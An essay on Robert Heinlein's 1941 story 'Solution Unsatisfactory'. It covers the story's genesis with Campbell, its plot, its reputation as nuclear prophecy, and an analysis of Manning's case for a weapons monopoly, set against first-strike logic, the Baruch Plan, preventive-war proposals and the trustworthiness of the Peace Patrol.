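# Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941) and the problem of sole control of a decisive weapon

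## The story and how it came to be written

"Solution Unsatisfactory" is a science fiction story by the American writer Robert A. Heinlein, published under the pen name Anson MacDonald in the May 1941 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In the story, the United States acquires a radioactive dust that, when spread from aircraft, kills everyone in a city and leaves the buildings standing. The dust is a superweapon, so far ahead of all other weapons that its sole owner can defeat any rival. The American government uses it to end the Second World War, then threatens every other country with it until they disarm. Six years later, the colonel who ran the weapons project is military dictator of the world, an outcome that nobody in the story wants, including him.

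Heinlein wrote the story in December 1940, less than five years before an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. For a while it was famous mainly as a prophecy, but its argument has lasted longer. His characters reason that whoever first holds a weapon with no defence against it must stop everyone else from getting it, quickly and by force, and they then have to work out who keeps it.

### Campbell's idea and Heinlein's plot

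The basic physics was public knowledge in 1940. Early in 1939 physicists had announced that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that may split other nuclei. Within months they were publicly discussing chain reactions. *Death dust, 1941*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), recounts that by the early 1940s atomic power and atomic bombs had become stock subjects for science journalists and science fiction writers. An attentive reader knew that the important isotope was the rare uranium-235, which would have to be separated from the common kind.

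A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material made beforehand, without a nuclear explosion, and the radiation poisons anyone who breathes the material in or stays near it. An atomic bomb, by contrast, destroys mostly by blast and heat, from a chain reaction that ends in about a millionth of a second. How long the ground remains deadly after a radiological attack depends on the material's half-life, the time its radioactivity takes to fall by half. Atom for atom, material with a shorter half-life gives off more intense radiation, but people can return sooner.

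Heinlein got the idea of using such a poison on cities from John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, who had trained as a physicist. *Death Dust*, an MIT Press Reader interview about the American and Soviet pursuit of these weapons, says the whole concept appears to have originated with Campbell.

The two men's letters survive, and Bill Higgins, who has a collection of them, set out the sequence in a comment under Wellerstein's post. On 12 November 1940 Campbell wrote to Heinlein outlining how the dust could end civilization. In his outline, the dust makes Berlin, Munich and Rome uninhabitable for six months in 1944. The Germans develop it too and hit British cities, and a second dusting of Germany defeats the Nazis. A depression follows, during which Communists dust the centres of government in Britain and elsewhere. The attacks spread to the United States and the Soviet Union, and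 by 1947 nobody can hold a big city. Campbell asked Heinlein what the world would look like in 1977.

Heinlein already knew something of the subject. He had published "Blowups Happen", about an atomic power plant, that September, and his friend Robert Cornog worked on cyclotrons at Berkeley. But Heinlein found Campbell's scheme hard to turn into a story. He wrote back on 1 December to explain why, and mentioned H. G. Wells's proposal for a world authority over aviation as a way to police uranium-235. The Peace Patrol, which controls both the dust and the aircraft in the finished story, looks very much like a full development of that idea.

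Heinlein was writing by 17 December, and on Christmas Eve he sent in a manuscript called "Foreign Policy". He wrote that he had turned Campbell's idea "upside down, inside out" and had shortened the time span so that one small group of characters could deal with the dust as best they could. In Campbell's outline the dust passes from one holder to another and everything collapses, but Heinlein asked what a few frightened officials would do in the weeks when only they had it.

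Campbell thought the result weak. On 2 January 1941 he wrote that the solution was "palpably synthetic and unsatisfactory", but that proper blurbing could make this defect the story's greatest strength, and he suggested the title it still has. He accepted the story five days later. In Astounding (1941) he printed a warning on the contents page that man was apt to have the irresistible weapon soon, with "no method of control". After the last line he added a note calling the solution unsatisfactory from start to finish and asking readers whether they could suggest a better one. Heinlein came to accept the description, writing in a 1980 foreword, which opens Baen's *Solution Unsatisfactory*, that the best anyone could say for the story was that the solution was still unsatisfactory and the dangers greater than ever.

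Heinlein published "Solution Unsatisfactory" under the pen name "Anson MacDonald" because, as the critic Alexei Panshin explains in *Sympathy for the Devil*, he kept that name for work that did not fit the shared future history behind the rest of his fiction. The same issue carried another of his stories, "Universe", under his own name. Readers ranked "Universe" first in the issue and "Solution Unsatisfactory" second. Heinlein's publishers reprinted "Solution Unsatisfactory" in a collection in the 1960s and in a larger one, *Expanded Universe*, in 1980.

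### What happens in the story

The narrator is John DeFries, a former schoolteacher who works as secretary to a new congressman, Clyde C. Manning. Manning is a retired colonel and chemical warfare expert whose army career ended because of a bad heart. In the Baen edition, the Chief of Staff persuades him to return to duty during the first session of the Seventy-eighth Congress, which puts the scene in 1943. Manning takes charge of a secret nuclear laboratory in Maryland and brings DeFries with him.

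The laboratory is making no progress on a uranium-235 bomb. Ridpath, the physicist in charge of explosives, thinks he could make one but cannot promise that it would not go off as soon as he loaded it. The decisive discovery comes from Estelle Karst, a physician and scientist who makes artificial radioactive materials for medical use. She tells Manning she thinks he is a warmonger. When she asks him for the help of a spectroscopist named Obre, Manning visits her workroom, where the air is full of shining motes, and DeFries realizes that the waste water from her air filter must be killing fish in Chesapeake Bay. Manning looks at the filter for several minutes. He then lets her have Obre on condition that she expands her research to include the most intense and the longest-lived materials she can make, though DeFries never learns whether anyone told her why.

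The narrator's dates are not quite consistent. He begins by saying that Karst perfected her process in April 1943, but he also says she was still asking for Obre the following winter. Panshin counts the date among the narrator's first lies. It may also be Heinlein's mistake, since he wrote the story in a few weeks.

By Christmas 1944 the laboratory holds just under ten thousand units of dust. One unit will kill a thousand people at normal dispersion, so the stock could kill nearly ten million. Manning's staff have tried it on six old horses, and Ridpath has found no defence. One night Manning considers recommending the execution of everyone who knows the process, himself included. By the next day he has dropped the idea, because somebody else would certainly rediscover it.

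Instead, early in 1945, he persuades the President to give Britain a supply on the condition that Washington dictates the terms afterwards. Britain is barely holding out against Germany, and the United States is still legally at peace. DeFries flies over with the cargo and holds it for just over a week while the President tries to avoid using it. The President talks twice by television with Germany's new Führer. The German ambassador watches a single dusting kill a herd of steers on the western prairie. Germany does not yield, even after British planes drop three rounds of leaflets: an offer of peace without vengeance, then photographs of the steers, and finally a warning to get out of the cities and stay out.

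Thirteen bombers then cross Berlin by night from different directions, though one could have carried the whole load. Film shot from the air the next morning shows busy streets with an unusual number of car accidents. On the second day people are streaming out of the city on foot, already dying. After a week nothing in the city is alive, not even a rat. The German government also collapses in about a week. On the day DeFries gets back to Maryland, Karst kills herself with the dust by going into the canning room and taking off her protective armour.

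Ridpath estimates that any modern radiation laboratory, knowing what happened to Berlin, could work out an equivalent process in six weeks and make enough dust for major destruction in six more. Manning persuades the Cabinet to act before anyone else can make the dust, and on 22 February the President issues the Peace Proclamation without going to Congress. It requires every country to disarm and to send all aircraft able to fly the Atlantic to a stretch of prairie near Fort Riley, Kansas, within a week. Britain and Japan comply, though by the time Japan does, an American fleet carrying enough dust for Japan's six biggest cities is halfway from Pearl Harbor to Kobe. The Eurasian Union, Heinlein's name for the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, agrees to everything and asks for a short delay over fuel. Nine of its bombers then arrive over Fort Riley and release their own dust instead of landing.

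DeFries calls what follows the Four-Days War. Manhattan alone loses over eight hundred thousand people. The toll would have been far higher, but a false rumour of bubonic plague had half emptied New York beforehand. DeFries suspects that Manning started it. American planes dust Vladivostok, Irkutsk and Moscow. One crew gets lost and dusts Ryazan instead of Moscow, and by chance knocks out the only plant in the Eurasian Union that makes the dust. DeFries admits that the United States would have lost without luck.

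Congress reconvenes in St. Louis. An American expedition spends 1945 and 1946 hunting down aircraft factories, radiation laboratories and uranium in the defeated country. New treaties give control of the dust to a Commission of World Safety, with Manning as a commissioner for life. Only the Commission's Peace Patrol holds the dust and the aircraft that can carry it. DeFries thinks the plan might have worked if Manning had had twenty years to train the Patrol, but he gets about five.

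On 17 February 1951 the President dies in a plane crash. His successor, an isolationist who has always opposed the Commission, summons Manning within days and demands his resignation. When Manning refuses, the new President tells him he is under arrest. Manning goes to the window and points out six Patrol bombers circling over the Capitol, none flown by an American-born pilot. He warns that if the President locks him up, no one in the room will live out the day. The only other events of the coup are some trouble at Fort Benning and in the Patrol's Lisbon wing.

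DeFries writes this account while dying of radiation poisoning, which he blames on his week with the canisters. He does not know whether Manning can make the Patrol trustworthy, or whether Manning's heart will last long enough to try. He ends by saying that he doesn't like anyone to have that kind of power, and "neither does Manning."

### Its reputation as prophecy

In 1946 Crown published Groff Conklin's large anthology *The Best of Science Fiction*, which opened with "Solution Unsatisfactory". In his preface, as Panshin reports it, Campbell called the story a Grade A example of prophecy, credited its success to the author's experience of both engineering and politics, and said he knew that physicists and engineers on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had read and discussed it. That last claim is believable, because *Astounding* had many subscribers inside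 the project, according to Dorian Lynskey's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*.

Conklin had not wanted the story in his book. In Panshin's reconstruction, an editor at Crown pressed him to include it, and he agreed only after reading in a newspaper that a Nobel laureate thought atomic weapons might force the United States to accept a dictator. He then warned readers against the story in his introduction. He said that writers who knew about fission in 1940 had "read the right science journals" and did not have second sight. He also thought the story's power politics were dangerous. Berger (1979), in *Nuclear Energy*, quotes a different complaint from Chandler Davis, who also wrote for Campbell. Davis said in a fan magazine of spring 1946 that his fellow fans seemed to care more that Anson MacDonald had predicted the danger than that their lives were at risk.

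Heinlein got a good deal right. His story has a secret government project that gathers the country's atomic physicists, an American weapon that destroys a city from the air in 1945, and a victor who immediately has to worry about Moscow making the same weapon. Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, finds that among the many pre-Hiroshima stories that put nuclear energy in a more or less contemporary setting, only this one dealt with weapons.

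Fiction had linked atomic weapons with world peace long before Heinlein. A 1914 novel by Wells included atomic bombs and a world government to control the material for them. Lynskey describes a 1915 novel in which a scientist called Pax uses a uranium-powered ray to blackmail the world into abolishing war. Such stories tended to begin with the invention of a weapon, continue with mass slaughter, and end with the survivors founding a peaceful world society together. Heinlein kept this sequence but ended it with a dictator whom everybody hates.

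Some of Heinlein's forecasts failed within months of the issue going on sale around 16 April 1941. In June Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which stays out of the war in the story. In December the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought in the United States, which never formally joins the war in the story. Heinlein's scientists also give up on the atomic bomb, which is odd given his reputation for predicting it. They conclude that there is not even a remote possibility, at that time, of using uranium-235 as an explosive.

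The dust has not held up well either. The Smyth Report, the official American account of the bomb project, said in 1945 that fission products could serve as a vicious sort of poison gas and that the United States had planned defences in case Germany used them. But Berger notes in his 1979 article that the Manhattan Project's engineers rejected "death dust" as impractical, and Panshin points to American tests in which the explosive that scattered radioactive material did more damage than the material. Those tests are better evidence about a small improvised device than about a large stock of purpose-made dust like Manning's, but no country has ever made such a stock.

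The mistake that matters most for the story's argument is about how hard the weapon would be to make. In the story, a good laboratory can make the dust in three months from a small supply of ore. Wellerstein estimates that the real bomb took the labour of almost one per cent of the American civilian workforce.

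## The case for seizing a monopoly, premise by premise

Manning makes his case in pieces, first to DeFries before Christmas 1944, then to the President in a private meeting, and finally to a divided Cabinet over several days. The case has four premises and a conclusion, set out here in order with the wording of the Baen edition.

1. Nothing protects people from the dust. It is the first weapon "against which there is no defense".
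2. Other countries will soon make it. Once they know what to look for, "the reinvention of the method is a mathematical certainty", so neither secrecy nor killing everyone who knows the process will help for long.
3. Whoever strikes first wins, so somebody will strike. "They'll hit us first to try to knock us out," Manning tells the Cabinet.
4. There is no time for Congress or a treaty. In DeFries's words, "the dusters would have been overhead before each senator had finished his say".
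5. Therefore the United States must disarm everyone while it alone has the weapon: "get the upper hand and keep it".

Nuclear strategists later developed terms for this kind of reasoning. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival before it can use its own weapons. A second strike is retaliation with weapons that survived a first strike. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could suffer a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither can gain by attacking. Manning proposes an ultimatum that gives the rival a week's notice and is backed by the threat of a first strike.

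### Is there really no defence?

Manning has nearly ten million lethal doses in stock and describes them as a gun pointed at everybody on earth. More than two billion people were alive in 1944, so the stock could kill fewer than one in two hundred of them. That is still plenty for a threat, and his laboratory is making more. The weaker part of the estimate is its assumption of "normal dispersion", meaning that the dust reaches people's lungs in the right amounts.

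Scientists were also interested in the idea. In May 1941, the month the story was published, the physicist Arthur Compton sent the American government *Report of the Uranium Committee*, which listed military uses for uranium fission. He put radioactive material scattered from aircraft first and bombs last. He thought the radioactive material might be the quickest use to achieve, though not before 1943.

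Two years later Compton studied the question again with Conant and Urey, two other senior scientists on the bomb project. Their findings, officially summarized in *Use of Radioactive Material as a Military Weapon*, support much of what Manning says. The three knew of no treatment for people who had inhaled the material, no effective protective clothing and no way to clean open ground. Nobody could see or smell it, and a fine enough powder would pass through a standard gas mask.

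But a powder that fine also behaves like a gas, and the wind thins it within minutes. Buildings shield the people inside them, so an attacker would need extremely high concentrations to do much harm in a city. Conant and colleagues thought Germany might use the material to keep troops off evacuated ground, to contaminate railway yards and airfields, or to spread panic and cause casualties in large cities. Unlike Manning, they advised the armed forces to begin studies at once if they wanted to be ready to use such weapons in case the enemy used them first. Meanwhile, according to *Fears of a German dirty bomb* (2013), the Manhattan Project secretly sent radiation alarms to its offices in Boston, Chicago, New York and elsewhere.

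After the war several governments tried to build the weapon. *Death Dust*, by William Potter and colleagues, lists programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Iraq, and a more doubtful one in Egypt. At least three of these countries tested radiological weapons, but none deployed them. The American programme chose tantalum-182, an isotope that had to be manufactured, but three of the same scholars told The MIT Press Reader that plutonium for bombs had priority. The armed services never found a mission for which they preferred the dust to chemical or nuclear weapons. Military use also required material with a half-life of between several weeks and about a year, so a stockpile would lose half its strength in that time.

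So Manning is wrong about the dust, or at least nobody has made dust that works as he describes. His argument still needs an answer, because a nuclear warhead on a long-range missile fits his description much better. When the Secretary of the Navy objects that people said the same of poison gas, tanks and aeroplanes, Manning answers that this time there really is no shield, which is nearly true for a city under nuclear attack. But a country can also protect itself by shooting down the bombers, as American fighters try to do over Fort Riley, or by deterring an attack with the assurance that the attacker would be destroyed in turn, which Manning hardly considers.

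### How long a monopoly lasts

Manning estimates that the monopoly will last about ninety days. The real American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the summer of 1945 to the Soviet test of August 1949.

He is right, though, to warn that using the weapon will give the secret away, because the main thing a rival needs to know is that it works. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima. The American government then published the Smyth Report, and the Russian translation helped Soviet engineers early in 1946, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early attempts to govern nuclear weapons. Spies helped more, saving the Soviet project about two years by estimates cited in FAS (1994), a publication of the Federation of American Scientists. On that estimate, perfect secrecy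 would have extended the monopoly to about six years. Manning's Secretary of State, who wants to keep the dust secret and let the rest of the world look out for itself, would have prolonged the monopoly but not made it permanent.

Some Americans predicted the length of the monopoly much better than others. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. They were almost exactly right. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and good uranium it needed. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

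During the war the American government had made the opposite error. Manning tells the Cabinet that the Germans were close behind in nuclear research and that only luck put America ahead. Many Manhattan Project scientists believed the same, but Wellerstein judges that no other nation was anywhere near a bomb. A government that acts on Manning's reasoning has to estimate its rival's progress from outside, and within one decade the American government overestimated Germany's progress and underestimated the Soviet Union's.

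### What the Americans did with four years

Four years is long enough for Congress to debate and diplomats to negotiate. Larner, the Secretary of Labor in Manning's Cabinet, proposes calling a world constitutional convention and giving the dust to the government it creates. Manning replies mostly by disparaging the peoples who would vote in it. In 1946 the United States tried a similar but much narrower approach.

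In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan for international control of atomic energy, written largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. The original plan left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto, as OSTI's *International Control* recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan that began with banning the weapons.

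On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. Peter Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained and that Gromyko would probably oppose the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, and the plan went no further.

Zaidi and Dafoe think several serious causes doomed the Baruch Plan. One was that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, before America gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. A deeper difficulty was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown foreigners so much of the Soviet Union that Stalin would have seen it as a mortal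 danger. Stalin also wanted a bomb anyway. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own.

Manning could fairly cite this as support, since there was time for a treaty and none was reached. But his premise is that delay is fatal, and the United States waited all four years, let its monopoly lapse, and did not suffer the attack he predicts.

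Some people at the time wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. The most famous was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose proposals changed considerably over time. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates calls for outright war from calls for war only if the Soviet Union refused international control. He then divides the conditional calls by whether the speaker expected the threat to work.

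On 1 September 1945 Russell wrote in a private letter that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to a world empire, could save the world, though he "should not dream" of advocating it. Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed forming a confederation and inviting the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to consider, he wrote, war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find". In a speech on 3 December 1947 he said he wanted an alliance strong enough to tell Russia to join or face war, and that he was inclined to think Russia would give way. In a letter to Walter Marseille in May 1948, he wrote that he no longer thought the Russians would yield without war, but he still endorsed the threat.

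That November, at Westminster School in London, Russell compared war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, and submission, and preferred the first. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. Perkins points out that he was answering a question about Britain's chances in another war. In 1953 Russell again denied having supported preventive war. But when a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

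His defenders think this confession made him sound worse than he had been. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat in order to prevent war. The published record supports that reading, but it matters more for judging Russell than for judging the policy. A threat of war is only as safe as the prediction that the other side will give in, and Russell went from hopeful to gloomy about that in about six months. He acknowledged the problem in the 1959 interview, saying that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

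John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, is the other person usually cited. People most often quote him asking why not bomb the Russians today if one is going to bomb them tomorrow, and why not at one o'clock if one is going to do it today at five. The evidence is thinner than for Russell. The remark comes from a Clay Blair article in *Life* in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death, and Blair dates it to 1950. If the date is right, a Soviet bomb test had already ended the monopoly that Russell wanted to exploit, and von Neumann was recommending war on a rival with a small arsenal.

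The Pentagon had its own secret plans. Perkins mentions BROILER and TROJAN, drawn up between 1946 and 1950, which included surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, though no president ordered such an attack.

### When striking first pays

An illustrative calculation shows what the case for a first strike depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, *q* the chance that the rival strikes if one waits, *L* the loss from being struck, and *c* the loss from striking, apart from any retaliation. Suppose that a rival who survives a first strike always hits back.

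Striking then costs *c* for certain and a further *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*. The expected loss from waiting is *qL*. Dividing both by *L*, striking has the lower expected loss only if

*q* > (1 − *p*) + *c*/*L*

Take *c*/*L* = 0.05, so that striking costs a twentieth as much as being struck.

| Chance that the strike disarms the rival (*p*) | Striking pays only if the chance of attack (*q*) is above |
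|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 |

A one-in-ten chance of being attacked, as one judges it, is enough to justify a strike that is almost sure to work, but one has to be nearly certain of the attack if the strike will probably fail. If *p*, the chance that the strike works, is below 0.05, even certainty of an attack would not justify striking, because the required probability is above 1.

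This is why the premise that whoever strikes first wins fails when weapons can survive an attack. A country that puts missiles in submarines, or in silos hard enough to withstand a near miss, lowers its enemy's *p*. If both sides do it, both thresholds rise towards certainty. Each side also knows that the other would gain nothing by attacking, so it has less reason to fear an attack, and *q* falls as well. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country has a secure second strike.

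Manning compares the world after the dust to a locked room full of men, each with a loaded .45, where everyone depends on the good will of the others to stay alive. A man who shoots first is safe from the man he has shot. With a secure second strike, a country that is attacked can still retaliate, so each country can rely on the others' wish to survive, which is more dependable than their good will.

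Manning even describes such a second strike to the Cabinet. After New York and Washington are gone, he says, the American army will still have planes and dust hidden somewhere else, and will use them to poison the enemy's cities. His account implies that the side that strikes first does not win, though he does not draw that conclusion. He expects the exchange to continue until about three-quarters of humanity is dead, but he denies that this prospect would stop anyone. He admits that it would be suicidal, "but it doesn't take brains to take a hand in this", and says a small group with a few aeroplanes would be enough.

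This is the best part of his case, and it depends on how cheap the dust is. Deterrence works only if there are few possible attackers, they have something to lose, and the victim can identify them afterwards. The atomic bomb was so expensive that the number of possible attackers stayed small. If any good laboratory could have made one in three months, four decades of nuclear deterrence would be much weaker evidence about whether Manning was wrong.

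Even during the monopoly, *p* was not close to 1. The United States had so few bombs that officials worried negotiations might reveal the number, and American planners did not think their reduced post-war forces could defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. Even without atomic bombs, the Soviet Union could have answered a strike with its army.

The harm a strike does also depends on whose deaths one counts. If a German or Russian life counts as much as an American one, and a strike kills about as many people as it saves, then *c*/*L* is about 1 and striking is never worthwhile. Manning avoids this result by assuming an enormous *L*, three-quarters of the human race. The millions who die in Berlin are well under one per cent of that. His argument therefore depends heavily on a forecast of total collapse that he calls his "best guess".

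In the story, Manning turns out to be right. The Eurasian Union already has the dust and attacks, and DeFries concludes that a President who had waited for Congress would have lost the country. But Heinlein chose that outcome, and he could as easily have written a Union that kept its dust and waited. Even within the story, the Four-Days War is not clear evidence for Manning, since the Union attacks when it does because the Peace Proclamation has set a deadline. DeFries counts this as an advantage: "we had rushed them, forced them to move before they were ready". Over eight hundred thousand people in Manhattan died as a result. The calculation above treats *q* as fixed and so leaves out the fact that an ultimatum raises it.

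A good reply on Manning's behalf is that surviving the Cold War does not show that it was safe. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war had been 2 per cent a year. Over forty years, the chance of at least one would have been about 55 per cent, leaving a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one altogether. Having survived once is therefore weak evidence about whether the risk was 2 per cent a year or almost nothing, and only people in a world that survived can look back and conclude that the risk was low.

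The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks deterrence has been proved safe, but it gives less support to preventive war. If *q* is 0.55 and *c*/*L* stays at 0.05, the inequality still requires a first strike to have at least an even chance of disarming the rival permanently. Permanent disarmament is hard to achieve. Manning himself thinks nobody can stop brains from working, so a country that has lost its laboratories can build new ones, and so can every country that was never a target. The victor has to keep searching and disarming the whole world indefinitely, which is why Manning needs a Peace Patrol as well as a victory.

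## Who can be trusted with the weapon

When the Four-Days War ends, the United States can destroy any country on earth and no country can hit back. This alarms the President who won the war. According to DeFries, the President expects American democracy to succumb to the temptation of empire. He wants to use the dust only to stop wars, never to protect American investments abroad or to extract trade agreements. But a President serves for only a few years, and he wants the peace to last "a century or so". DeFries compares keeping the dust out of unfit hands to squaring the circle.

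### How the Patrol should work

The President and Manning start with treaties. In agreements with Britain, Germany and the Eurasian Union, the United States promises to keep the world's peace and not to misuse its power. The President hopes the treaties will bind his successors. But the United States is now the only armed country, so if a later President breaks these promises, the other countries can only complain.

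So the two men put the weapon under the Commission of World Safety, as far out of the government's reach as they can. Its members serve for life, like Supreme Court justices, so that no politician can threaten their jobs. They swear to preserve the peace of the world. Congress accepts this oath only after a struggle, because every similar oath had been to the Constitution. Members need not be American, but all except three are. The exceptions are the director of the Red Cross, a Swiss history professor, and Igor Rimski, who had invented the dust process independently and was in prison when the Americans found him after the dusting of Moscow.

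Life tenure protects judges from pressure. Alexander Hamilton defended it in 1788 partly on the ground that courts control neither armed force nor public money, so a bad judge can do only limited harm. That argument doesn't extend to the commissioners, because they have sole control of the decisive weapon.

The Commission also takes charge of the world's aircraft, because the dust is a poor weapon without them and a bomber is harder to hide than a canister. Panshin doubts that so small a force could find every secret laboratory. He does not mention the "weasel", a radiation detector that the Americans set out in grids to locate uranium, or the rewards for informers, which DeFries says worked remarkably well. The aircraft rule has other weaknesses. Airlines want their planes back, and each concession would put more possible bombers in the air. The rule also removes the last means of fighting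 the Patrol.

The first patrolmen are American Army and Navy pilots. Investigators check their records, habits and friends, and psychologists examine them by the best methods available, "which weren't good enough". The final choice depends on two interviews, one with Manning and one with the President. Manning trusts the President's ability to spot phonies more than any of the tests. The best method of selection therefore depends on one politician's instinct, which is lost when he dies in a plane crash.

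Later recruits are to come from schools open to young people of every race and nationality, so that the Patrol will not favour one country. Each patrolman will guard every country except his own, and will not go home during his service. This spares him a choice between his orders and his family, but a man who knows nobody in the city below him also has less reason to refuse a criminal order. DeFries calls these men "Janizaries", after the Ottoman infantry corps that for centuries took Christian boys from their families and raised them to serve the sultan. The comparison is an unlucky one, because the Janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and went on installing and deposing sultans until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

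The schools will teach loyalty to the Commission and to the human race. But the human race cannot give orders, so the cadets will learn to obey whoever speaks for it. After that, DeFries admits, only their characters and "the watch they kept on each other" will protect mankind from disaster. Manning also wants a strong esprit de corps, which tends to make men cover for one another. Heinlein had tried a similar answer the year before in "The Roads Must Roll", where an elite corps of engineers runs the moving roads on which the American economy depends. Its hero puts down a revolt and decides on more supervision, "check and re-check". In *Reading Heinlein Subjectively* (1973), Alexei and Cory Panshin object that society is as vulnerable at the end of that story as at the beginning.

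### Washington, February 1951

The new President tries to take the weapon back about five years into the twenty that Manning needed. Among the men with him is a senator who has campaigned to use the Patrol to recover expropriated holdings in South America and Rhodesia. The late President had ruled out that sort of use, so the senator's presence is the best evidence in favor of Manning's refusal to resign. The evidence is somewhat weaker because DeFries did not witness the scene. He was at the office carrying out Manning's orders, and he introduces his account of the decisive moment with "I can visualize Manning".

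Manning begins with a good legal case that the new President cannot dismiss him, because his appointment, like a Supreme Court justice's, is for life. But Congress can repeal the act that created the Commission, and had twice failed to do so only because the old President vetoed the repeal. The new President would presumably have signed it, and Manning would then have lost his post lawfully. It is also odd for Manning to rely on the law, since in 1945 he told the Cabinet to stay alive first and straighten out the legal aspects later, citing Andrew Jackson's defiance of the Supreme Court as a precedent.

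The safeguards work in Manning's favour. Life tenure gives him grounds to refuse, and the monopoly of aircraft leaves the President with little to send against six bombers. Foreign recruitment supplies pilots who were not born in the country they are threatening, and Manning points this out because it makes the threat believable. The other commissioners, who ought to restrain him, are missing from the scene, and DeFries mentions no vote or consultation. Manning had the orders for that day ready in a sealed envelope in his safe.

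If Manning had resigned, the Patrol would have passed to a government whose friends wanted to use it to recover property, and countries that had disarmed on a promise of fair treatment would have been at its mercy. By refusing, he keeps the Patrol from becoming one government's tool, but he also makes it a dictatorship answerable only to him. His good intentions help very little, since the people under the bombers cannot verify them or remove him if they change.

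Several arrangements could have eased this dilemma. The treaties referred to an eventual joint trust, in which several governments might have shared control. Alternatively, one organisation could have kept the dust and another the aircraft, so that neither could kill a city alone. Manning's reason for haste in 1945 was that a rival would strike while the Senate debated, but by 1951 no rival had any dust. Ridpath estimated that an illegal laboratory would need weeks to make some, which left time for a vote.

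Harold Urey, the Nobel laureate whose remarks swayed Conklin, had also argued that the government would have to move faster than its divided powers allowed "if everybody has atomic bombs", as Panshin quotes him in *The Riddle of "Solution Unsatisfactory"*. That argument assumes many armed states, so it does not support a dictator in a world where only one body is armed.

Shared control has risks too. A partner with a veto can protect its own cheating, which is why Baruch would not allow a veto in 1946, and two organisations can conspire. Still, under shared control Manning would have had to win over more than one chain of command, whereas in the story he needs only six planes.

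### After Manning

Before the coup, the President could have nominated a new commissioner and the Senate could have confirmed him. Afterwards there is no one to take Manning's place if his heart fails. Panshin asks whom the patrolmen serve once the Commission has lost its authority. They might become Manning's private army, seize power for themselves or simply go home. The outbreak in the Lisbon wing, which led to wholesale dismissals, suggests that some of them had not accepted becoming Manning's private army.

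A healthier head of the Patrol would only postpone the problem. Suppose that each head serves for twenty years and has a 90 per cent chance of being trustworthy, which is a generous estimate for absolute rulers. A century of peace would require five trustworthy heads in a row, because each would hold the only decisive weapon and nobody could vote him out. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The odds are probably worse, since the job would attract people who want it for the wrong reasons.

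### Whether to believe DeFries

Conklin warned readers against the story because he took it as a defence of dictatorship and disagreed with what he saw as Heinlein's political bias. Much in the text supports his reading. DeFries calls Manning wise and benevolent, the Cabinet members who object mostly come off badly, and the attack Manning fears does arrive. Käkelä, in *Managing and Manipulating History*, finds something similar in other early work by Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, where a constant sense of crisis leads to authoritarian solutions.

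But the ending makes it hard to call the story an endorsement, since even the man who admires Manning most cannot be happy in the world Manning has made. A reader can fairly take this as a warning about what an irresistible weapon does to the country that owns it. Panshin and Panshin take a position between the two readings. They write that Manning "can trust himself, but he cannot trust society", and that Heinlein could see no alternative to a society that was falling apart.

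Alexei Panshin later went much further and argued that Manning wanted power from the start and that DeFries, his loyal secretary, is lying to protect him. Panshin begins with the opening lines, where DeFries credits Estelle Karst with perfecting the process under a Federal Emergency Defense Authority that never appears again. Panshin thinks DeFries is shifting the blame onto her. But DeFries also writes that the laboratory moved from research to manufacture "entirely on Manning's initiative and authority", which would be a strange thing to volunteer if he were covering for Manning.

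Panshin's better evidence is how Manning gets to the President. Manning refuses to tell the Chief of Staff or the Secretary of War what the meeting is about, and threatens to go to the majority leader in the House if they won't arrange it. He leaves the meeting with an agreement to use the dust in a war his country has not joined. Larner, the Secretary of Labor, later says the dust would never have fallen on Berlin if he had known in time, and Manning seems to have made sure that people like Larner did not know.

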